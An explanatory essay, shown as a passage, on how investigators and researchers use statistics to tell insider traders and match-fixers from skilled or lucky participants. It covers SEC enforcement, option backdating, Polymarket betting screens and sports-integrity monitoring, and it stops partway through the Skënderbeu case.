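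Prosecuted trades are a biased sample of illegal ones, and Ahern tried to correct for this. The authorities can pursue a trade only if somebody notices it, and large, late and clumsy purchases are easier to notice. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also has reason to choose cases it can win. Augustin and colleagues found that the odds of an SEC lawsuit were 1.87 times as high for takeovers of above-median value, and about twice as high when the bidder was foreign. They could not tell whether such deals attract more insider trading or just more attention. Some cases never become public, for example when the SEC settles out of court to protect an informant.

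This weakens one of Augustin and colleagues' comparisons. The option trades in SEC lawsuits were nearly all purchases of short-dated, out-of-the-money calls, with a median date 11 days before the announcement, and the abnormal volume before takeovers was concentrated in the same kind of option. They treat the resemblance as a sign that much of the abnormal volume was illegal. But if investigators look for cheap calls bought shortly before an announcement, their cases will be full of such trades even if most insiders buy shares.

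The SEC was only slightly more likely to sue over a takeover if call volume had been abnormal. It sued over 154 of the 1,859 takeovers, including 9% of those with abnormal call volume and 8% of those without. Either the volume test is poor at finding illegal trading or the SEC finds its cases in other ways. We can't tell which from these lawsuits, because the SEC chose which cases to bring.

### From the event to the trader

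SEC investigations traditionally began with information from outside the agency, and the law firm Brooks Pierce lists the sources as whistleblowers, reports of suspicious activity, and referrals from exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. After a merger announcement, FINRA's analysts look for unusual trading in the shares. They can then ask the companies for the names of people who knew about the deal beforehand, and compare those names with the people who traded.

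This works badly against someone who makes a modest profit on each of many deals, because no single trade stands out. In 2010 the SEC set up an Analysis and Detection Center to search for such people directly. According to Fortune (2016), the center searches billions of rows of trading data, going back 15 years, for individuals who repeatedly made well-timed trades ahead of corporate news. One of its tools, ARTEMIS, combines trading histories with account-holder data and other sources so that analysts can follow many traders across many companies over time, according to Michael Piwowar of the SEC (New England Biz Law Update, 2018).

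The SEC does not publish the thresholds or error rates of these searches, but an invented example shows how luck can produce a suspicious record. Suppose a company has a 0.2% chance of receiving a bid in any given fortnight, and an account buys shares in 50 companies over several years. The chance that at least four of them receive a bid within a fortnight of the purchase is about 1 in 290,000. Among 10 million such accounts, about 34 would be expected to have four or more hits by luck. Five hits would be much stronger evidence, because fewer than one account would be expected to have that many by luck.

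Those odds apply to people who pick shares without regard to takeovers, but some investors specialise in likely targets. If their purchases are ten times as likely to precede a bid, one in 56 of them will have four hits or more. An analyst whose null model ignores this specialisation will therefore mistake some good researchers for insider traders.

Relationships can help to distinguish inside information from skill. Suppose ten banks each advise on a tenth of takeovers, and the same bank advised on all six deals that an account traded successfully. The chance of six unrelated deals sharing an adviser is 10 × 0.1⁶, or 1 in 100,000. A skilled forecaster has no obvious reason to be right only about one bank's clients, but someone with a friend at the bank does. According to Arnold & Porter's *The SEC's "Trader-Based" Approach to Insider Trading Enforcement* (2016), SEC enforcement official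 Scott Friestad described the aim that year as "connecting patterns of trading to sources of material nonpublic information".

The Center's analysts found Gary Pusey, a plumber, in this way. His trades made him a suspect but did not show how a plumber knew about mergers. The authorities traced the information to a friend, Steven McClatchey, who had access to Barclays' deals through his job at the bank. McClatchey had tipped Pusey off in return for cash and free work on his bathroom. Both men pleaded guilty in 2016.

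Fortune counted nine insider trading cases that began with the Center's analysis, about 7% of those the SEC had brought since 2014. Such searches are most valuable when suspects have hidden all other evidence, because brokers still have records of the trades. In 2017 the SEC accused seven people of making millions from confidential information on 30 corporate deals. It said data analysis had uncovered the trading even though they allegedly used shell companies, code words and self-destructing messages, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (2019).

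### Suspiciously lucky grant dates

The timing of transactions exposed stock-option backdating, which nobody had publicly reported. Companies often pay executives partly in options to buy shares at the market price on the day of the grant. The lower the price that day, the more the options are worth. During the 1990s and early 2000s, several researchers noticed that share prices tended to rise abnormally just after these grants.

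Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, found that share prices fell before executives received option grants and rose afterwards. Inside information was a plausible explanation, since executives who knew that good news was coming might arrange to receive their options first. But part of the pattern came from movements in the whole market, which executives could hardly have predicted. Lie suspected a simpler explanation that required no forecast, which was that some grant dates were picked after the prices were known. *Options Study Becomes Required Reading* recounts that he suggested in a 2005 paper that "at least some of the awards are timed retroactively".

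Even a single company's record could be hard to explain by luck. A month has about 21 trading days, so a date chosen in advance without any foresight has about a 1 in 21 chance of having the month's lowest price. The chance of this happening for six grants in a row is about 1 in 86 million. A search through 10,000 companies would have less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a record by luck.

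A rule change then allowed a much better test. From 29 August 2002, the SEC required companies to report grants within two business days. An executive who expected good news could still profit, but a company that complied could no longer wait a month and then choose a favourable past date for the grant. Heron and Lie (2007), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, found that the price pattern became much weaker after the change. It vanished for grants reported within a day, persisted for those reported later, and tended to grow with the delay. Good timing based on inside information would not depend on how quickly the grant was reported, so backdating explains most of the pattern.

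Heron and Lie later estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 23% of unscheduled grants priced at the market before the rule, and 10% after it. Among the later grants, the share was 7% for those reported on time and 19.9% for those reported late.

By March 2007 more than 250 companies faced internal reviews or official investigations. The grant dates alone were not enough to convict most of them. Suppose 23% of grants are manipulated and always followed by a price rise, while honest grants are followed by one half the time. A grant followed by a rise then has only a 37% chance of being manipulated. Backdating could also be legal if a company disclosed it and accounted for it properly, so investigators needed board minutes, emails and accounts to establish who had chosen the date, when, and what they had told shareholders.

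## Can insiders be told from skilled or lucky bettors on prediction markets?

On 27 December 2025 somebody opened a Polymarket account and began betting that Nicolás Maduro would be out of power by the end of January. The account had spent about $34,000 by the time American soldiers captured Maduro on 3 January, and it made a profit of $409,882. Two other new accounts, opened about twelve and six hours before the public announcement, made about $75,000 and $142,000 respectively from the same bet.

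These figures come from a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, of London Business School and Yale. Nechepurenko points out that the largest profit is within about a dollar of the $409,881 that prosecutors say the Army master sergeant Gannon Van Dyke made. He does not claim that the account with that profit was Van Dyke's, because the study does not identify the account's owner.

Jury selection for Van Dyke's trial began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), and Fisher reported that lawyers expected to give opening statements the next day. The charges include theft of nonpublic government information, commodities fraud and wire fraud, and Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that Polymarket's contracts are not swaps, a type of derivative covered by federal commodities law. Tupikova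 explains in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026) that the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground but left the question for the trial. The defence also plans to argue that people did not widely regard such bets by soldiers as illegal or improper. Both arguments concern the law and what Van Dyke believed, and neither depends on how unlikely his profits were.

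### A ledger without names

Researchers can use Polymarket's public ledger to see the price, size and time of each account's trades and, later, whether the bets won. Stock exchanges keep such records private, so most of the researchers in the previous section had to work with daily order totals or with cases the authorities had already brought. Outsiders can test a method on every Polymarket account and check one another's work.

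The ledger doesn't show who owns an account. According to Business Insider's *'Informed' traders on Polymarket netted $143 million in 'anomalous' profit since 2024* (2026), Polymarket's offshore exchange collects no identifying information beyond an email address. One person can also own several accounts, so a loss in one may offset a suspicious profit in another. Some accounts may not be making real bets. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at Columbia University found signs of wash trading in 14% of 1.26 million accounts.

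### Does the screen select its own winners?

Mitts and Ofir's screen, which flagged 210,718 suspicious pairings of an account with a market, judges each pairing separately because an insider may know about only one event. It combines five signals:

- the bet is large compared with other people's bets
- it is large compared with the account's usual bets
- it makes a profit
- it comes shortly before the event or the end of the market
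- the account bets almost entirely in one direction.

Mitts and Ofir applied this method to more than 93,000 markets between February 2024 and February 2026. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in what Mitts and Ofir call anomalous profit.

Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, objected that the score weights profit heavily. He told Business Insider that a winning bet gets more weight than an otherwise identical losing one. A high win rate among the flagged bets is therefore partly a result of how the screen chose them.

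A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a screen gives each bet one point for each of five signals, one of which is profit, and flags any bet with at least three points. Nobody has any information, half of all bets win, and each of the other four signals appears in half of all bets, independently of the others and of the result. A winning bet gets a point for profit, so it needs two of the other four signals to be flagged, and 11 in 16 winning bets will have them. A losing bet needs three of the four, and 5 in 16 will have them. The flagged bets will therefore have a win rate of 11/16, or 69%.

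This figure is close to 69.9% only by coincidence, since Mitts and Ofir's score is more elaborate. But the example shows that a win rate near 70% need not reflect any foresight. The real win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance, but a selection effect of only six or seven percentage points could produce that, because the standard deviation of the win rate over 210,718 independent bets is about a tenth of a point. Mitts and Ofir used a permutation test, which compares the real result with results from shuffled data. Such a test removes the selection bias only if it reruns the whole screen, including the profit signal, after each shuffle.

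Crane's objection also applies to the comparison with prices in Macey and Enriques, where only the pairings with the highest suspicion scores clearly beat their prices. A score that rises with profit will put winners near the top and losers near the bottom even if everyone is guessing, so this result doesn't by itself show that the score finds informed traders.

The screen probably caught some insiders. One account, ricosuave666, made about $155,000 by betting on the timing of Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025. Its gains closely matched those that Israeli authorities attributed to a person charged with using military secrets. Yet the account's most suspicious bet ranked only 3,662nd. Most of the top 20 were bets on the 2024 American election, where people could gain an edge by building better models of the vote. Mitts counts such bettors as informed because their models were not public.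 In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, he calls the method "just a statistical screen" and says it cannot show that anyone acquired information improperly.

Mitts and Ofir say the $143 million is almost certainly a lower bound, because the screen ignores positions below $500 and misses people who keep their bets small to avoid detection. But the figure also includes the winnings of good forecasters and lucky gamblers, so it could exceed the profits of insiders. A fairer test would score bets on the four signals other than profit and check whether the highest-scoring bets won more often than their prices implied.

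### Long-shot bets on military action

*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the nonprofit Anti-Corruption Data Collective, selected bets by size and price rather than profit. It defined a long shot as at least $2,500 spent by one account within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less, and found 66,425 such bets between January 2021 and March 2026.

| Markets | Long-shot bets that won |
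|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Political | 25% |
| Military and defence | 52% |

If these bets were fairly priced, any group of them should win at most 35% of the time on average, because none cost more than 35 cents per dollar of payout. The military figure is therefore hard to explain by selection or by a habit of choosing favourites. The prices were too low, at least in the markets that attracted these bets.

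But bets on the same operation win or lose together, so the figure may depend on a few events. Suppose people place 30 long-shot bets on one strike that happens and three on each of nine strikes that do not. Then 30 of 57 bets win, or 53%, although only one strike in ten happens. Insiders could have placed the 30 winning bets, but so could people who noticed warships gathering or who copied the first few bets. An analyst would have to count operations as well as bets to rule out that a few events produced the figure.

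The timing of bets also suggests inside information. In the last twelve hours before military markets closed, more long-shot bets backed the winning side than the losing side. Some of these bettors may just have been quick, because a market can stay open after the event, and someone who sees the first reports of explosions can buy before the price adjusts. Quick reactions don't explain bets placed before an operation began. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective describes 19 long-shot bets, worth $164,292, in the hours before the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Eight accounts made a combined $1.8 million, although the operation used decoy bombers and gave no public sign of its timing.

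Markets on whether an event will happen on a particular day are especially attractive to someone who knows the timing. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, shares cost on average 10 cents for a one-day window and 43 cents for a window longer than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet makes a profit of $9,000 on the one-day window and about $1,300 on the longer one. Most ordinary bettors who expect an attack soon can't use the better odds because they don't know which day to choose.

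In August 2026 the collective published *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), a profile of the accounts behind such bets. It sorted 12,355 accounts, which had placed 78,496 long-shot bets, into 7,761 "small fish", 3,278 high-volume "whales", 760 bots and 556 "orcas", its name for potential insiders. It also identified 152 suspicious accounts in military markets. Those accounts made $8 million, according to *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026).

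These categories describe betting habits, and nobody has confirmed that the 556 orcas are insiders. Some may only have copied an insider's bets from the public ledger. An investigator can check who bought first, but that person might have acted on a rumour.

### Reversing the bets

Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck across an account's whole history. They used the complete record of Polymarket trading from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in trades. For each account, they kept the events, prices, sizes and times of the trades but chose the direction at random, so that a purchase might become a sale. Bets on the same event changed direction together. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the account's real profit with the simulated profits.

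If someone makes ten equal bets at even odds on unrelated events and wins nine, picking the side of each bet at random would do at least as well 11 times in 1,024, a p-value of 0.011. For eight wins, the p-value is 0.055. Gómez-Cram and colleagues classed an account as a skilled winner if its p-value was below 0.05, so an account with these ten bets would need at least nine wins to qualify.

The researchers counted 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled. Another 29% had made money without passing the test for skill, and the researchers called them lucky winners. Large profits were a poor guide to skill, since only 12% of the most profitable accounts passed, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

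The 3.14% figure seems to include a great many accounts that had no chance of passing the test. Nechepurenko reports that the main analysis covered only accounts that had traded in at least ten events, but 54,477 is 3.14% of about 1.73 million, which is practically every account on the platform. Including so many ineligible accounts would explain why the figure is lower than luck alone should produce, since a test at the 5% level flags about 5% of people who are guessing.

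Whether the result is impressive depends on how many accounts were eligible. If about 1.09 million were, luck alone would produce all 54,477 winners classified as skilled. If only 300,000 were, luck would produce about 15,000, and most of the winners classified as skilled would need another explanation. Readers can't tell from the headline percentage which case applies.

Persistence is better evidence. Gómez-Cram and colleagues divided the events at random into two sets and found that 44% of the accounts that passed in the first set also passed in the second. Luck alone would have produced about 5%. To reach 44%, at least 41% of the accounts that passed in the first set must have had some lasting advantage, even if every one of those skilled accounts passed again. Published studies of mutual-fund managers find a repeat rate of roughly 10%.

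Some of that persistence may come from betting style. If someone buys shares at 90 cents in ten unrelated events and the prices are fair, the chance that all ten win is 35%. But if the test gives both directions equal weight, as Nechepurenko's description suggests, only one in 1,024 random choices of direction for the ten bets does as well, so the bettor counts as skilled. The opposite happens with long shots. The chance of winning at least four of ten bets at 10 cents is only 1.3%, but a bettor who wins four gets a p-value of 0.06 and fails the test.

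Bettors who like favourites will probably keep buying them, so they may pass the test repeatedly without any insight. Researchers could correct for this by holding each bettor's choices fixed and drawing outcomes at random, using the probabilities implied by the prices. But the skilled accounts' orders predicted both later price changes and final outcomes, which a taste for favourites wouldn't explain so easily.

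Jia and Sun found weaker persistence over a shorter period. They followed 1,101 accounts chosen for their recent profits and trading activity. The odds of making money in a given week were 2.63 times as high for accounts that had made money the week before. Given one account that went on to make money and one that did not, their fullest model ranked the pair correctly 68% of the time. This fell to 58% when they left out accounts with no profit or loss in the previous week, so part of the apparent persistence came from inactive accounts staying inactive.

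### Repeated success and inside information

A bettor who passes the sign test year after year probably has a real advantage, but most lasting advantages don't require inside information. Sport accounted for 35% of the trading volume in Gómez-Cram and colleagues' data and cryptocurrency for 19%, and people can do well in both by using public information quickly.

Nechepurenko suggests running the test separately for each subject, since repeated success in bets on secret military operations would be more suspicious than success in basketball. This makes the result easier to interpret but leaves fewer events in each test. For example, an account might have traded in 15 events, only two of them military. There are four ways to choose the directions of two bets, so the p-value for those two cannot fall below one in four, however well the account did.

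Repeated success may also come from repeated access to inside information, and the trades look the same as a skilled bettor's. NPR's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026) describes a bettor who made $316,346 from five bets on pardons by President Joe Biden. Mitts told NPR that the odds of this happening by chance were "virtually zero". He said the bettor might have been a White House insider, or might have had the information without being one. A friend of a staff member or someone who overheard a conversation could have made the same bets.

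### The one-time insider

The sign test cannot detect an insider who bets on only one event. With one event there are only two possible directions, including the one the bettor chose, so the p-value is at least one half. With four events it is at least 1 in 16. An account must bet on at least five events for its p-value to fall below 0.05, and with exactly five, its real choices must beat all 31 alternatives. This is why Gómez-Cram and colleagues' test classed the three Maduro accounts as lucky.

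Even with a better test of results, a single win gives only limited evidence that a bettor had inside information. An insider wins with probability at most 1, and an uninformed bettor who pays a fair price p wins with probability p, so a win multiplies the odds that the bettor was informed by at most 1/p. The account opened on 27 December spent about $33,900 and received about $443,800, so it paid about 7.6 cents for each dollar it received. Its win therefore multiplies the odds by at most about 13. If one in 1,000 people making such bets had inside information, the win would raise the probability that this bettor did to at most about 1.3%.

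The thirteen trades that prosecutors count all depended on the same operation, so they amount to a single bet. By contrast, winning ten unrelated bets at even odds can multiply the odds that a bettor was not just lucky by up to 1,024. Some other long records also contain few independent bets. Mitts and Ofir mention a trader who made more than $1 million by predicting Google's list of the year's most popular searches. If those predictions came from one leaked list, the trader had only one piece of information, however many markets it helped to win.

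The rest of the evidence has to come from how the person behaved. Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore wrote a separate rule for suspected insiders. It flags an account that:

- opened no more than seven days before an event
- bet only on that event and stopped once the market had settled
- traded at least $1,000
- made at least $1,000 in profit.

The rule flagged 1,950 accounts. Their average profit was $15,013, but the median was $2,758, so a few large winners made much of the profit.

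Nobody has published the rule's precision, the share of flagged accounts that belonged to insiders. The Maduro bets can't establish it, because Gómez-Cram and colleagues used that case to motivate the rule. A strict reading of the rule would also exclude one of the three accounts, because it placed another bet, of $4,000, after Maduro's capture.

Innocent newcomers could easily make up most of the 1,950. Suppose 3,900 people join Polymarket during an exciting week, bet $1,000 each at even odds on one event and never return. About half will win $1,000 and so meet the rule. Nechepurenko adds that some people open a new account for each event to protect their privacy or collect promotional rewards.

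The flagged accounts' bets strongly predicted how markets would end and, much less strongly, the next change in price. Nechepurenko takes the first result as consistent with the rule catching real insiders. But Crane's objection applies here too, because the rule flags only accounts that made at least $1,000, and people who make that much on an event have usually picked the right side. A more informative test would drop the profit requirement, include the new accounts that lost, and compare how often the whole group's bets won with the prices they paid.

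Losing bettors can look just as suspicious as winning ones. In *Guessing Games*, Sethi describes an account that opened on 14 January 2026 and spent more than $40,000 betting that the United States would strike Iran that same day. It placed all its bets within about three and a half hours, at an average of 15.6 cents a share. No strike came. The owner may have believed a false rumour, but Sethi suggests that a trader could also imitate an insider on purpose. Other people would see the bets and push up the price, and the trader could then sell shares in the same outcome from another account. The first account would record a loss, and nobody would connect it with the second account's profits.

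### How much of the move came before the news?

The methods above all judge accounts. An investigator can also judge a market by asking how far its price had moved before the public learned what had happened. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, calls this the information leakage score:

score = (price at the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

Suppose a market opens at 0.10, stands at 0.40 when the news breaks, and settles at 1. The score is

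(0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.33,

so a third of the total move came before the news. A score of 0 means that the price was back at its opening level when the news broke. A negative score means that it had moved the wrong way.

Like the event studies that regulators use for shares, the score depends on knowing when the news became public. If a Telegram channel had reported the event an hour earlier, when the price was 0.15, the score in the example would be 0.06 instead of 0.33. Nechepurenko calculated the score for a real market on whether American forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. It was 0.11 when he used the time of the first public reports he could find, and −0.33 when he used the time one hour before the market settled.

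An analyst can apply the second method automatically to thousands of markets, but in a trial on 725 markets, scores based on settlement times did not distinguish markets that ended with a public event from a comparison group. Finding the time of the news for each market takes much more work, and many markets lack complete price data. Of the 18 Iran markets that Nechepurenko considered, only one met all his requirements.

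A market can also score high without a leak. Its price may rise from 0.10 to 0.40 because troops are visibly gathering at a border, or because good forecasters have noticed something that others missed. Nechepurenko excludes markets that open below 0.10 or above 0.90, since small changes there can produce misleading scores, but this doesn't distinguish price moves based on public evidence from those based on secret information.

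The score can also miss leaks, especially in the type of market that accounts for most of the documented cases of suspected insider trading. Traders in these markets typically bet on whether something will happen by a certain date, so the price should fall as time runs out. Suppose such a market opens at 0.10 with 30 days to go, and the event is equally likely on each day. With three days left, the fair price based on public information is about 0.01. If insiders buy enough to hold the price at 0.10 until the news breaks at that point, the score is exactly zero, even though the price is ten times the fair one. An analyst could compare the price with this falling baseline instead of the opening price, but would then need a good estimate of how often such events happen.

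An insider who bets a small amount in a busy market may not move the price, and if the price does move, the score does not identify who moved it. Nechepurenko proposes calculating scores for the seven Maduro and Venezuela contracts that settled as "yes", but has not yet done so. Even if all seven scored high, investigators would still have to examine the same three accounts and everyone else who bought before the announcement.

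## How do sports monitors infer that a match was fixed?

Sports monitors mostly look for fixing in the betting on a match, because people who pay a player to lose usually plan to recover the money by betting. Their bets can shift the odds even if the player's performance looks genuine. When fixers don't need to bet, investigators have to look for evidence in the results.

### When odds move too far

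A monitor needs a forecast of what the odds should be, and the bookmakers' opening odds are a good starting point. Decimal odds give the total payout on a winning one-dollar bet. The odds below are invented.

| Result | Opening odds | Probability | Odds at kick-off | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 2.00 | 48.6% | 2.60 | 37.5% |
| Draw | 3.60 | 27.0% | 3.60 | 27.1% |
| Away win | 4.00 | 24.3% | 2.75 | 35.4% |

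Odds of 4.00 would imply a 25% chance if the bookmaker made no profit. But the bookmaker builds in a margin, so 1/2.00, 1/3.60 and 1/4.00 add up to 1.028 instead of 1. Dividing each by 1.028 gives probabilities that add up to 100%.

By kick-off, the away team's chance of winning has risen by 11.1 percentage points. Suppose the home team has lost its best striker to injury and, judging from past matches, this accounts for 3 of those points. The other 8.1 points are unexplained. If unexplained moves in similar matches have a standard deviation of 2 points, the z-score is about 4. If these moves followed a bell curve, a company that monitors 800,000 matches a year would see about 25 moves this large in matches that weren't fixed. In practice, it would probably see many more.

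Once play starts, the forecast has to change with the score and the time left. Suppose a match normally produces 2.7 goals at a steady rate, and the score is 1–0 with 15 minutes to go. The expected number of further goals is 0.45. If goals arrive independently, the chance of at least two more is

1 − e^(−0.45) × (1 + 0.45) ≈ 7.5%,

so fair odds would be about 13. If bookmakers are offering only 4, somebody has probably bet heavily on late goals. A red card might explain some of the difference, but an uneventful quarter of an hour would not.

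The economist David Forrest and colleagues describe this kind of comparison between forecast and market odds in their 2016 review of the fraud detection system of the sports data company Sportradar. Such a review can check whether the method is sensible, but not how many fixes the system misses, because nobody has a complete list of fixed matches.

The current system tracks odds at more than 600 bookmakers and individual accounts at hundreds of betting operators, according to Sportradar's *Integrity in Action 2025* (2026). The account data can reveal a fix that doesn't move the main odds. In one soccer match, the odds on the result stayed stable while accounts that rarely bet on corner kicks suddenly placed similar amounts on a corner-kick market within short periods. Software flagged the bets, and analysts then judged them suspicious.

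Analysts review every alert for innocent causes. The International Tennis Integrity Agency's *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* lists several, including badly set odds, fatigue, playing conditions and well-informed betting. Well-informed betting is especially hard to rule out. If a player's friend knows about a sore knee and bets against the player, the odds may move just as they would before a fix, even though the player is trying to win. An analyst who already knows that the bets won may also be too quick to reject an innocent explanation, so it would be better to grade how suspicious the betting looks before checking the result.

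### Counting alerts

Sportradar counted 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025, down from 1,128 in 2024. The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), whose members are betting companies, reported 300 alerts in its *Sports Betting Integrity Report 2025*. The two organizations' counts for individual sports differ greatly.

| Sport | Sportradar: suspicious matches, 2025 | IBIA: alerts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
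| Soccer | 618 | 110 |
| Basketball | 233 | 27 |
| Tennis | 78 | 74 |
| Table tennis | 65 | 34 |
| Cricket | 59 | 6 |

IBIA monitors more than 1.5 million events a year, so it raised an alert for about one event in 5,000. Sportradar's rate was one in 709. The two organisations watch different competitions and have different data. Neither figure is an estimate of how many matches were fixed, although Sportradar calls its figure a "match-fixing rate".

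Sportradar says the rate improved from one in 608 the year before. But its figures imply that the number of matches counted rose from about 686,000 to 791,000, while the number of suspicious matches hardly changed. If the added matches were in competitions with little fixing, the rate would have fallen even if fixing had not declined.

Better detection can raise the count of suspicious cases. Sportradar's cricket count rose from 16 to 59, which the company attributes partly to its improved software and partly to the growth of short-format competitions. IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) likewise links a 29% rise in alerts to wider coverage and better analysis. A low count can also have an innocent cause. A bookmaker that accepts only small bets is of little use to a fixer, and *MGA Review* (2026) reports the Malta Gaming Authority's finding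 that operators may report few suspicious bets because they control risk tightly.

Confirmed cases are much rarer than alerts. IBIA says its data helped prove 54 matches corrupt in findings announced in 2025. Dividing 54 by the 300 alerts would not give the share that were right, because investigations can take years and some of the 54 matches probably date from earlier. Sportradar reports that the number of suspicious matches identified with AI rose from 436 to 682 and takes this as a sign of greater precision, but the count doesn't show how many of those matches were fixed.

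### Sumo wrestlers with seven wins

A wrestler may lose on purpose as a favour or for cash, without anyone placing a bet. Monitors then can't detect the fix from the odds, but they might detect it from the results. In *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002), Duggan and Levitt looked for such fixing in more than 32,000 Japanese sumo bouts held between January 1989 and January 2000.

In sumo's top ranks, each wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament. A wrestler with eight wins moves up the rankings and one with seven moves down. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, while other wins are worth about three each. A wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has much more to gain than an opponent with eight wins has to lose, so both can benefit from a deal in which the opponent loses on purpose.

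If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%. Wrestlers who needed one more win on the last day won about 25 percentage points more often than expected, even when Duggan and Levitt compared those bouts with others between the same two wrestlers. For wrestlers still within reach of eight wins, the excess was about 15 points on day 14 and 11 points on day 13, and there was no excess on day 11.

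If both wrestlers have an equal chance of winning an honest bout, and the one who needs the win always gets it in a fixed bout, then each fixed bout adds half a win on average. An excess of 25 percentage points would then mean that wrestlers had fixed half of these last-day bouts. But a wrestler with so much at stake may also try harder, which could produce some or all of the excess.

Duggan and Levitt therefore checked what happened when the same two wrestlers next met. The wrestler who had been trying to reach eight wins won about 7 percentage points less often than expected, a shortfall of more than six standard errors. By the meeting after that, results were back to normal. This pattern looks like wrestlers repaying a favour by deliberately losing the next match.

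The reversal also depended on who had won the crucial bout. Wrestlers who had won it did about 10 points worse in the next meeting than in the two meetings before it, while those who had lost it did only 1.5 points worse. Extra effort doesn't explain this difference, but a deal does, because only a wrestler whose opponent let him win has a favor to return. The reversal was too small to return the whole favor, so Duggan and Levitt suspect that wrestlers also paid cash, though they have no direct evidence.

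They tested several other predictions:

- In three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of fixing, the excess wins disappeared.
- They also disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize and so had a reason not to lose.
- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win did 26 points better than usual. Duggan and Levitt found no significant excess in bouts involving the supposedly honest ones.
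- Wrestlers from certain pairs of stables, the groups in which they live and train, did especially well against each other when either side needed a win.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Three tournaments are a small sample, and the whistle-blowers may have formed some of their opinions by watching the same bouts. Two further predictions got no clear support. Wrestlers who met more often should have found it easier to make deals, but the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Wrestlers in their last year should have found it harder, and they did do slightly worse, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

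In 2011 Japanese police found text messages about fixing bouts on wrestlers' phones, and the sumo association cancelled its March tournament. The messages showed that wrestlers did agree to fix bouts, but they were sent years after the period the study covers, so they can't confirm its estimate of how often this happened.

### Favourites that win by too little

In American college basketball, many people bet on the point spread. If a team is a 12-point favourite, a bet on it pays only if the team wins by more than 12. In point shaving, a player on the favoured team takes a bribe to keep the margin below the spread, so the team can still win the game, by eight points for example, while bets on it lose.

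The economist Justin Wolfers studied 44,120 college games played between 1989 and 2005. As Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006) reports, all favourites together beat the spread 50.01% of the time, but teams favoured by 12 points or more did so only 48.37% of the time. Wolfers estimated that corruption affected about 6% of these lopsided games, or about 500. That implies roughly 8,300 lopsided games, so the shortfall from 50% is about three standard deviations, which bad luck does not explain very well.

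Wolfers's main test compared narrow wins with wide ones. If honest margins are symmetrical around the spread, a 12-point favourite should win by 1 to 11 points about as often as by 13 to 23. Point shaving would move some games from the second group to the first. He found too many strong favourites in the first group, but not an unusual number of outright losses.

Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, looked for the same pattern in games where point shaving was implausible. Some games had no betting line in Las Vegas, so a fixer would have had trouble placing a large bet. They used published team ratings to estimate what the spread would have been, and found that winning margins were distributed in much the same way as in games with a line. They also used changes in the spread before a game to identify games unlikely to be fixed, since gamblers who know about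 a fix would bet on the underdog and tend to shrink the spread. The pattern appeared in those games too.

Ordinary tactics could also make a lead shrink. A team that leads by 20 points late in the game wants to use up time, even if that means taking worse shots, while the losing team hurries. If the leader misses out on more points by stalling than its opponent does by hurrying, its lead will tend to shrink.

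Gregory (2017), in *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?*, built a model of teams that care only about winning. Each team has 35 seconds to shoot and must decide whether to take the current opportunity or wait for a better one. He fitted the model to the first halves of real games and used it to simulate the second halves. The simulated games contained no corruption, yet Wolfers's test gave about the same rate of point shaving for them as Wolfers had found.

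*A case study in sports law analytics* reviews other tests by later researchers. Borghesi found the pattern in professional basketball and football, where players had far more money to lose. Borghesi and Dare found that strong favourites held their opponents to fewer points than expected. Widespread point shaving should have let opponents score more, since Stevin Smith, the player at the centre of a 1994 scandal at Arizona State, had told investigators that he shaved points mainly by slacking on defence. In Wolfers's favour, Diemer and Leeds found no sign of the pattern in the national championship tournament, where players have more reason to win and more people are watching, though a difference in tactics could also explain this.

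Wolfers's test can't measure how common point shaving is, because honest games produce the same pattern. The evidence from sumo is stronger because Duggan and Levitt found results that the rival explanation, extra effort, doesn't predict. If wrestlers had only tried harder when they needed a win, we wouldn't expect the winners to do badly against the same opponents next time. We also wouldn't expect the excess wins to be missing from the bouts of wrestlers whom a former wrestler had named as honest. The effort explanation would need a separate assumption to account for each of these results.

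### Skënderbeu and comfortable satisfaction

Sports bodies sometimes have to decide whether to punish a club based largely on betting data. Many of their decisions can be appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). In match-fixing cases, CAS usually asks whether it is comfortably satisfied that the accusation is true, a standard stricter than the balance of probabilities but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Unlike FIDE's threshold for chess, this standard is not numerical, so the judges have to decide how much weight to give a betting analysis.

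In June 2016 UEFA, which governs European football, barred the Albanian champions Skënderbeu from the next season's Champions League. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018), UEFA had concluded that more than 50 of the club's matches had been manipulated for betting. The court dismissed the club's appeal in July 2016.

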